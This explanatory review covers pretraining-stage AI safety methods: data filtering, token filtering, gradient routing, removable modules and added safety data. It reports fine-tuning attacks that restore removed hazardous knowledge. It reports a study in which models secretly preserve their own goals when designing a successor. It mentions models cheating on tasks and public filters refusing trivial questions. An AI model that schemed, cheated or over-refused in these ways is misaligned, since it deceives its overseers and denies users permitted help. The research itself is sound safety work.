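Filtering in two stages can keep more of the harmless documents. Suppose a keyword search flags 98 percent of the targets and 8 percent of the harmless documents. A slower classifier then reads only the flagged documents and confirms 97 percent of the targets and 5 percent of the harmless documents among those it reads. Together they catch 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95 percent, of the targets. The false-positive rate falls to 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.4 percent, so the filter removes 1.6 million harmless documents instead of 4 million, and the classifier reads about 32 million documents instead of 400 million. But the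 classifier can't catch targets that the keyword search missed, so the keyword list has to be broad. Developers can also run two filters side by side and remove whatever either one flags, which catches more targets but also removes more harmless documents.

Real filters have similar problems. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one with 98 percent recall and 44 percent precision that removed over 8 percent of the training data. More than half of what it removed was harmless.

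### Removing biothreat knowledge from a 6.9-billion-parameter model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the most thorough public test of a two-stage filter. First, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents related to WMDP-Bio. Pretraining documents containing fewer than two of these terms, 91.58 percent of the total, were kept without further review. A classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples then decided which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips, and the classifier used an estimated 0.83 percent of the computation needed to train the model.

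O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens formed a closing phase with more instructional and specialised text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. The strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of those in the closing phase. A weaker filter treated the pretraining data in the same way but used both the keyword list and the classifier on the closing phase, which reduced the removals there to 4.96 percent.

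The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, the level at which O'Brien and colleagues had decided to stop training. Filtering suppressed the knowledge tested by these questions about as well as the best methods applied after training, and unrelated abilities did not decline.

Filtering did much better than post-training safeguards when O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biothreat-related text, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model could. Existing safeguards usually fail within several hundred steps of such training. The filtered models still resisted substantially at up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the work, points out that the best-known safeguards only suppress knowledge. Further training can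 therefore bring that knowledge back, whereas it has to teach a filtered model the material for the first time.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls measures of this kind "uniquely durable" because a user can't reactivate a capability that the model never acquired. That is true, but a user can still teach the model the capability from scratch. The 300 million tokens in the attack amount to about 0.05 percent of the tokens in the original training, so although filtering is impressively resistant compared with other safeguards, overcoming it may still take little training compared with building a model. Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in their context.

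The models were small by current standards, and O'Brien and colleagues tested them on single questions, without training them to be chatbots or agents. The experiment is therefore good evidence that filtering facts out of the training data keeps a model from recalling them. It is much weaker evidence about Drexler's worry that a far more capable model could infer the missing facts.

### A better classifier that made a worse filter

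Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). They found that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to how well it filters training data. They had no labelled documents to test classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version trained only to be helpful wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions.

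They tried six kinds of classifier. The simplest searched for names from a list of dangerous things. Another used two language models, one ordinary and one specialised in dangerous text, and flagged any document that the specialised model predicted much better. Sonnet, given a written description of harmful content, scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). A much smaller fine-tuned model reached 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the entire dataset.

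The filter achieved nothing when Sonnet rechecked what the small classifier had flagged. A language model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differed too much from the synthetic documents used to score the classifiers. Adding the name search to the small classifier didn't consistently help either. Only pretraining a model on the filtered data revealed these failures, which is a strong reason not to skip the final comparison.

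Chen and colleagues settled on the small classifier alone. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the model's advantage over chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The model showed no significant loss in prose, code or general knowledge. That is encouraging, but the safety gain was modest, because the model kept two thirds of the hazardous knowledge it would otherwise have had, which was a fairly small amount. Stricter thresholds removed more of that knowledge but also weakened the model elsewhere, mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology. They left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

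### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence on it belongs to the domain being removed. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead. They couldn't train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they chose medicine as the domain to remove and treated biology as the subject most at risk among those they wanted to keep.

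Their milder method leaves a flagged token in the text but doesn't train the model to predict it. In the pretraining loss, this means multiplying each term by a switch mₜ:

L(w) = − Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; w),

where mₜ is 0 for flagged tokens and 1 for the rest. The model can still read the flagged tokens as context for later ones. The stricter method, token removal, also replaces them with a placeholder, at some cost to the coherence of the text.

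Labelled tokens are harder to find than labelled documents. Rathi and Radford created theirs by applying a sparse autoencoder to an existing model. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They picked out 600 features connected with medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Neighbouring tokens then needed to activate only one, so that the label could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just its last word. They used these labels to train a small classifier that reads text in both directions, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or computer security depending on the context.

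For the same damage to medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to biology knowledge than document filtering, and its advantage grew with model size. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. To match the 1.8-billion-parameter models, an unfiltered model would need about 30 times less computation for document filtering and over 7,000 times less for token removal. The computation in an efficient training run grows roughly with the square of the model's size, so the document-filtered model would predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered one about as well as a model of 20 million. The smallest model they trained had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure probably depends on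 extending a trend line.

The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The token-filtered models were roughly ten times less likely to answer open questions about health correctly, and some of their wrong answers were fluent, such as the claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. A filtered model may still try to answer questions it lacks the knowledge for, so the developer has to train it to refuse them.

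The stronger effect of filtering in larger models is encouraging, but the fine-tuning results are less so. Restoring medical performance took only about 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, a standard method for making a trained model unlearn a subject. After token removal, it took 13 times as many. The result for document filtering is far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, although the subject, models and measure of recovery all differed. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their original training.

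Imperfect labels reduced the effect, but Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier could still make a good filter if they lowered its threshold and had enough computation for pretraining. As in the arithmetic above, a lower threshold removes more of the unwanted text but also more harmless text, and that loss matters less when text is plentiful.

### Cyber data and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Companies could run these comparisons at much larger scale but seldom publish them. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies avoid revealing how they pretrain models because of competition and concern about copyright. OpenAI did disclose that it had filtered the pretraining data of its 2025 open-weight model for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes more basic filters, which remove duplicates,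 unnecessary personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. It leaves filters for particular harms to future training.

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI gave an unusually informative account of filtering training data when it announced the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rising steadily as post-training increased. The company traced the rise to security material in a general dataset used midway through training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Before the open release, it removed the security content from both and kept the general coding content.

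Moonshot tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0 percent.

Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it still succeeds about four times out of five. The old K3 succeeded 33.3 percent of the time, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Training without the cuts would have raised that rate by about 57 points, and the cuts prevented only a sixth of the increase.

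The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower goal than making the model harmless. Constantin adds that DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's test, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it. An attacker who can already download V4.1-Flash gains little from K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. But this standard allows more hacking ability whenever any developer releases a stronger model, so it can't keep the absolute level of risk down.

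Other Chinese companies have made similar choices, partly in response to their government's proposal to ban exports of AI tools for attacking important targets. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model.

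### Broad domains and narrow behaviours

Moonshot's result may have been modest for at least two reasons. The cuts came after K3's pretraining, so whatever K3 had already learned about security remained in its weights. Also, exploiting a flaw consists largely of reading code, finding errors in it and testing ideas, which a coding model must be able to do. A filter can remove descriptions of attacks much more easily than the general skills a capable model can use to construct them.

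The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Part of the reason is that a filter's precision falls when its targets are rarer. If a domain makes up 5 percent of the 400 million documents, the classifier with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate reaches a precision of about 83 percent. If the targets make up only 0.001 percent, precision falls to about 0.1 percent, and the filter discards around a thousand harmless documents for every target. Filtering out a broad domain also removes much of the related material from which a model could infer what is missing.

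Behaviours such as flattery and deceit appear in ordinary language throughout novels, emails and news reports, so there may be no distinct set of documents to remove. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI system might deceive its developers or sabotage their work. This might keep a model from learning particular strategies, but its training data would still contain many examples of people deceiving one another.

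Removing examples of a behaviour can make it harder to control. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work in which models trained on fewer examples of toxic text were worse at recognising it and harder to train to respond to it properly. Their own models showed the opposite pattern with medicine. After the same refusal training, the model filtered by token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. They attribute this to the model only having to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That shortcut isn't available for toxic remarks, which consist of familiar words. Within medicine, the filtered models were also poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily train such a model to discuss one and refuse the other.

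Developers also can't always tell which documents produce a capability. Some text improves a model's performance in the domain they want to filter out without containing facts about that domain, so a classifier that detects those facts won't remove it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats this as an unsolved research problem.

### What defenders and scientists lose

Filtering takes knowledge away from every user of a model, including the people who would use it to prevent harm. The experiments don't refute this objection. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities, but a vaccine researcher needs abilities closely related to the filtered material. The questions in WMDP-Bio are harmless and cover subjects such as viral vectors, which are also used in gene therapy. A low score therefore reflects both a gain in safety and some loss of usefulness. Rathi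 and Radford's experiment is an extreme example, since a model without medical knowledge would be no use for summarising hospital notes.

The objection is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. A company that wants to repair its software has to find the same flaws as an attacker, and may need to exploit a flaw to prove that it is serious. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. In biology, far fewer people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous details, and an attack could do damage that a software update can't repair. It seems reasonable to filter the most dangerous biological details strictly and to remove less security data, because each removal also weakens defenders.

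The loss also matters less if defenders can get the knowledge another way. A laboratory can put its own documents into a filtered model's context, but so can an attacker who has the same documents. A developer can also release filtered weights to the public and serve a more capable model to approved users. According to Ding and Anderson, Anthropic already restricts access this way by offering Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Filtering the pretraining data makes it expensive to offer both models, because each needs its own pretraining run. Some researchers therefore try to confine the sensitive knowledge to a removable part of a single model.

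## Confining knowledge to parts of the model that can be removed

A developer can also leave sensitive documents in the training data and control which part of the model learns from them. If most of what a model learns from virology papers ends up in a known group of weights, the developer can delete that group before release and keep an intact copy for approved users. The developer still has to label the sensitive documents, but failing to label some of them does less harm than it does with filtering.

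### Gradient routing

The basic technique comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. Ordinary training adjusts every weight according to the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. Gradient routing multiplies each adjustment by a mask that depends on the document. In its simplest form, the update to weight j after document z is

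wⱼ ← wⱼ − η mⱼ(z) ∂L(z)/∂wⱼ,

where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The mask mⱼ(z) is 1 if the document may change the weight and 0 if it may not. For a labelled virology paper, it is 1 for the removable weights and 0 for the rest. All the weights still take part in predicting the text. The switch in Rathi and Radford's token filter decided whether the model learned from a token, whereas this mask decides where the learning goes.

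Suppose a model has only two weights, a kept weight r and a removable weight f, and its confidence in some fact about viruses is r + f. Both weights start at 0. The loss is ½(1 − r − f)² and the learning rate η is 0.5, so each document that states the fact moves every weight it is allowed to change by half of the remaining error. In ordinary training, the first document moves both weights to 0.5. The model is then fully confident, but deleting f would remove only half of that confidence. With routing, three labelled documents move f to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875 while r stays at 0, so deleting f removes everything the model learned.

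Cloud and colleagues tested routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They targeted the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, which made up a fifth of the total. When every target story had a label, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the target knowledge than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of the target stories. However, routing also made the model worse at the other stories.

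They also routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "PCR", in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the chosen region at first hurt the model's performance on ordinary text more than on virology text. After a short repair and a little retraining on virology, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The removal was therefore selective in the end, but the initial damage shows that the model had also used the region for ordinary text.

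### Why missing labels do less harm

In the two-weight model, suppose a fourth document contains the same fact but has no label, so it may change both weights. Only 0.125 of the error is left by then, so r rises only to about 0.06. A filtered model would have skipped the three labelled documents and learned from the fourth with r alone, which would rise to 0.5. Further unlabelled documents would move r closer to 1 in the filtered model but would not change the routed model, which already predicts them correctly.

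Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Labelled documents build up features in the removable region, and those features also help to predict related unlabelled documents, so the rest of the model learns less from them. The effect depends on the order of the documents. If the unlabelled document had come first, r would have gone straight to 0.5. With documents in random order and very small steps, every target document moves f but only the unlabelled ones move r, so r ends at u/(1 + u), where u is the share of target documents that are unlabelled. If half the labels were missing, a third of the knowledge would remain after deletion.

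Real models can absorb related material even when the labels are very narrow. Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single position in a model's internal activity. Afterwards, the tokens most closely associated with that position included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. But absorption depends on the removable part being active when the model reads unlabelled documents. An older design had two modules, one for labelled target stories and one for everything else. It failed to remove the target knowledge unless every target story had a label, because the second module learned from the unlabelled ones.

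*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) attributes a similar effect to interference. The shared weights change with every document, so later updates disrupt what they have learned about a rare fact. Weights reserved for a few documents are disrupted less and learn the fact sooner, after which training does little more to teach it to the shared weights. Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own combination of removable neurons. Disabling one article's neurons removed most of the facts found only in that article and preserved facts repeated elsewhere, much as retraining the model without the article would have.

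This is useful for removing a copyrighted article, but it would be a problem for removing a dangerous technique that appears in hundreds of papers. If each paper counted as a separate source, the technique would probably be stored in the shared weights. The developer would have to group the papers in advance, as Ghosal and colleagues did when they treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source and removed them together.

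### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* introduced a stricter version of gradient routing called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. Cloud and colleagues had masked the signals passing backwards through the model, and only in some layers. This disrupted training and still let some target knowledge reach the other weights. SGTM masks the weight updates themselves, as in the formula above, in every layer. It also trains the model to work without the removable weights by switching them off for some of the harmless documents.

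| Document | Removable weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | Used and updated | Used but not updated |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Used and updated | Used and updated |
| Confidently labelled harmless | Switched off | Used and updated |

In one test, a model with 64 million parameters was trained on stories in English and Spanish, and Spanish was the knowledge to be removed. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model left after removal had learned about as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. That is a leakage of about 0.7 percent. Filtering has a leakage of 100 percent by definition, because it treats unlabelled text as harmless. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

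These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. Deleting weights can raise a model's loss by more than the removed knowledge accounts for, and the leakage measurement omits the correction that the paper applies elsewhere. Spanish is also much easier to tell apart from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology.

A harder test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. The target was biology articles, as identified by Wikipedia's own topic classifier. The comparison included a weak filter, which removed only those articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to match each model's performance. A higher figure means worse performance, which is desirable only for biology.

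| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures arise because the saved computation was used to train the filtered models on more text about other subjects. SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter, but it damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects much more than the weak filter did. The paper argues that SGTM gives the better trade-off because it left less biology knowledge than filtering did for the same level of other knowledge. That is true, but a developer who mainly wanted to preserve medical knowledge might still reasonably choose the weak filter, which removed nearly as much biology.

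SGTM was about as hard to reverse as filtering. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore the original biology performance for SGTM and the strict filter, 325 for the weak filter and 50 for RMU, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford also used for comparison. The 350 steps contained about 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two thirds of the biology tokens used to train the unfiltered model. Some of the removal was shallower than this suggests, because the SGTM model at first relearned faster than a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, before the two converged.

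### Separate modules for separate subjects

One removable region gives a developer two versions of a model. Researchers at the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, extended the idea to several regions, one for each sensitive subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer has a large core and several small modules, and its output is

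h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where E₁ is the core, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and mᵢ is 1 for a part that is switched on and 0 for one that is off. The core is always on. A virology document switches on the virology module and always updates it, but updates the general weights only with a probability that the developers choose.

That probability sets how strictly the model separates its knowledge. At zero, less of a deleted subject remains in the model, but the model is also worse at learning the subjects it is meant to keep. Roland and colleagues settled on 0.3 for a small model trained on children's stories and 0.5 for larger models trained on realistic data, so the sensitive documents updated the general weights quite often.

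A model's compute ratio is the fraction of training that an ordinary model, trained on all the data, needs to match its performance. In the small model (26 million parameters), GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.95 on story topics it kept and 0.77 on topics it removed. Models trained separately on filtered data scored 0.96 and 0.78. The scores on removed topics look high because general knowledge of English helps with any story. In one test, the prompt described a boy who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the module for alien stories switched on, the model wrote about a small glowing alien. With the module deleted, it wrote about tiny robots in the fields.

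In the more realistic experiment, Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM performed similarly to the filtered models on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. It was also about as resistant to fine-tuning meant to restore the removed knowledge, which undid most of the effect of an unlearning method applied after training. But the attacker had only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to restore some of the knowledge, as it would in a filtered model.

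GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. In a model with 400 million parameters trained with half the labels missing, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. This is strong evidence for absorption, but the missing labels were spread at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss documents that look unusual, and a module may also absorb those documents least well. Roland and colleagues list non-random labeling errors among their open questions.

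In the main comparison, GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between kept and removed subjects widened with size when measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, though, the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the removed subjects, so a developer can't use a scaling trend in the compute ratio to judge whether a much larger model would be safe.

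A simpler method did nearly as well in most of these tests. The developer trains a filtered model, freezes it and then fine-tunes a small adapter (a set of extra weights) on each sensitive subject. But it did no better than filtering when labels were missing, and performance fell when several adapters were switched on at once. GRAM's modules could be combined without this loss, so one training run with four modules gave 16 possible configurations.

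### One training run and two versions

Removable weights are attractive mainly because they save the cost of a second pretraining run. A single run produces both a full model for, say, a vetted biosecurity laboratory and a reduced one for everyone else. The developer can also wait to decide what to release until tests have shown what the full model can do. And if a classifier wrongly labels a harmless paper as dangerous, approved users can still benefit from that paper through the full model.

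In the Wikipedia experiment, however, strict masking left even the full SGTM model weak at biology, because so few weights had been allowed to learn it. An unfiltered model would have matched its performance in biology with 85 percent less computation. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports that looser masking cut this figure to 30 percent, but the reduced version then kept more biology knowledge than a filtered model. Developers therefore have to balance the full version's usefulness against the reduced version's safety.

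A developer who uses removable modules also has a dangerous model on its servers from the time of training, and must protect it from theft, from insiders and from mistakes that switch a module on for the wrong customer. Filtering the training data never creates weights that contain the removed material, so a thief who copies the weights gains little of it. Before an open-weight release, a developer must delete the removable module from the file, because anyone who downloads a module that is only switched off can switch it back on.

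Filtering therefore seems the better choice when nobody needs the full version of the model and the labels are good. Removable weights make more sense when the developer would build a full version anyway, or can't label the data reliably. Neither method helps much if the dangerous knowledge is too hard to separate from useful knowledge, or if a user can supply that knowledge in the context.

It is also unclear how well the separation would survive post-training, which could teach the general weights to do what a module did before. Roland and colleagues tested only how well their models predict text and did not turn them into assistants. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) later used routing during post-training, but to remove bad behavior instead of knowledge. When a monitor detects a model cheating on a task, they direct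 the resulting updates into extra neurons, which they later delete.

No developer has publicly said that it uses removable weights in a production model. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and is not sure that it ever will. Anthropic uses other means to offer more and less restricted versions of a model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, was built on the restricted model Mythos and would have the same hacking abilities without its safeguards. The public version still contained the knowledge, and Anthropic relied on filters to block dangerous requests. At launch, the filters reacted even to the question "What is protein?"

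## Adding training data to shape behaviour

Developers often want to stop a model from misusing knowledge without removing the knowledge itself. A hospital summariser, for example, needs information about which doses are fatal. Developers can try to teach the model not to misuse such information by adding documents to its pretraining data or changing the ones already there.

Suppose the training data include a forum post on how to track a former partner's phone. A filter would delete the post. Developers could instead have a language model rewrite it as an article on how stalkers do this and how it affects their victims, or turn it into a conversation in which someone asks for this help and gets a refusal with reasons. They could also keep the post but insert a control token, a special marker that labels the surrounding text as bad. Or they could write new documents in which an AI system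 declines such a request, hoping that a model acting as an AI assistant will draw on its training data about AI assistants.

Post-training already teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can undo this training. The argument for starting earlier is that what models learn in pretraining might last longer.

### Marking text as good or bad

The approach goes back to Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, who trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. In their most successful method, a classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and a control token meaning "good" or "bad" went in front of it. The loss became

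L(w) = − Σ log p(cᵢ, sᵢ | c₁, s₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, sᵢ₋₁ ; w),

where sᵢ is a sentence and cᵢ is its token. An ordinary model learns only the mixture of the two kinds of sentence,

p(s) = p(good) p(s | good) + p(bad) p(s | bad),

so if 5 percent of the training sentences are toxic, roughly 5 percent of its unprompted sentences will be too. With control tokens, the model learns the two parts separately, and the developer starts each output with the good token.

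This cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering the data was also effective, but it reduced general ability more in two of the three tasks that Korbak and colleagues tried. Using the tokens throughout training worked better than adding them late. In a task about personal information, the model produced 0.0013 items per character with the tokens from the start, 0.0018 with them for the second half of training and 0.0023 with them for the last tenth.

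To test the models, another language model wrote hostile prompts over several rounds, using the most successful ones as examples for the next round. The model trained with tokens throughout took ten rounds to leak as much personal information as a model given tokens only late in training leaked after one, but the amount it leaked was still rising after the tenth round. Such a model can still produce the bad text, and anyone who can start its output with the bad token can request that text directly.

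### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined several methods to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They graded web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite those graded 1 to 3. For example, a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why. They turned documents graded 4 or 5 into refusals of requests, and then into essays on why the requests were wrong.

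The researchers also inserted a control token at random points in harmful training text. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure considers several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to that token.

After ordinary safety post-training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The differences appeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned them on harmless school mathematics problems.

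| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents graded 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral essays added as well | 20.0% |
| With the control token and search as well | 8.4% |

The model that saw only safe documents did worst. The additions are cumulative, so the table doesn't show the effect of each one alone, but together they halved the success rate even without the token. Introducing the token only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30 percent, which supports teaching it in pretraining. But the best result also depends on the search procedure, which anyone running an open-weight model can leave out.

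### Writing about AI systems

Training data contain many stories and papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model more likely to behave that way. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most discussion of AI removed by a keyword filter. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

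In the test, each model played an AI system choosing between two actions. In one question, the system is designing its successor and can either make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly preserve its own goals. Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action (the one its developers wouldn't want) 45 percent of the time. Adding good examples to the data lowered the rate to 9 percent, a much larger drop than removing discussion of AI, which lowered it to 31 percent. Adding bad examples raised it to 51 percent.

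Tice and colleagues had generated the documents from the test's own scenarios, about 2,800 for each question, so the model might just have learned the answers. But good examples still reduced the rate from 40 to 6 percent on 1,503 other questions that had no matching documents, so the effect extended to new scenarios, at least in the same two-choice format.

The effect may not extend much further. Broader fiction about admirable AI systems, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than the targeted documents. The targeted documents had little effect on general personality tests, and they lowered average scores on ability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

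The advantage persisted after post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples picked the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained with ordinary data. The advantage also persisted after harmless fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. The good examples did not reliably protect against fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice, which made every model more broadly misaligned.

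Better post-training might achieve much of the same improvement. With no special instructions, the model with good examples had a rate of 13 percent after post-training. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, open models of similar size that did not train on these synthetic documents, had rates of 17 and 15 percent. Their training differed in many other ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the experiment's post-training was a fairly weak baseline.

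### Early, late or throughout

Adding data late in training is much more convenient, because a developer can do it with an existing model and try again if it fails. Tice and colleagues compared adding text throughout training, only during midtraining (a final stage that makes up about 9 percent of training and uses higher-quality data), and only in an extra 1 percent of training at the end. The figures are rates of misaligned choices after post-training, with no special instructions given to the model.

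| Added text | When | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 35% |
| AI behaving well | Throughout | 9% | 13% |
| AI behaving well | Midtraining | 6% | 24% |
| AI behaving well | Final 1% | 1% | 15% |
| AI behaving badly | Throughout | 51% | 27% |
| AI behaving badly | Midtraining | 67% | 45% |
| AI behaving badly | Final 1% | 74% | 46% |

Text added late in training has the largest immediate effect, but post-training also reduces that effect more. Good examples in the final 1 percent of training still did almost as well after post-training as good examples throughout, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. The weaker result for midtraining has no obvious explanation, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences between single runs.

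Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the data from *Safety Pretraining*. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Each model began with safe documents only, and they added the rewritten text and refusals at the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or not at all.

With ordinary text generation, starting after 20 or 60 percent produced the safest models before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it was better to start at about 20 percent, or possibly at the beginning. With the search procedure that avoids the control token, starting at the beginning was best, except against attack strings optimised by computer, where starting at 20 or 60 percent was better. Starting earlier didn't noticeably harm general ability.

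A model that starts earlier also sees more of the added data, so the effects of timing and quantity are mixed together. But quantity can't be all that matters, because starting at the beginning did not always work best. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn about safety better once it has learned basic language and facts, but that it needs long training with the control token before the token reliably signals harm.

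This fits the other experiments fairly well. Korbak and colleagues found that control tokens worked best when used throughout training, but they never tried introducing them after 20 percent of training. A developer who plans to use control tokens should therefore probably start early. A developer who only wants to add examples of good conduct can wait, and could reasonably try adding them in the last 1 percent of training before paying for a new pretraining run.

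### Toxic data that makes correction easier

The poor results from training only on safe documents suggest that a model may need to see bad conduct to avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic text. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up 0 to 25 percent of the data.

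They then tried to make the models less toxic. One method was steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it generates text. Researchers find a direction in that activity that separates toxic from harmless text, then push the activity toward the harmless side. The scores below measure the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100.

| Correction | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
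|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
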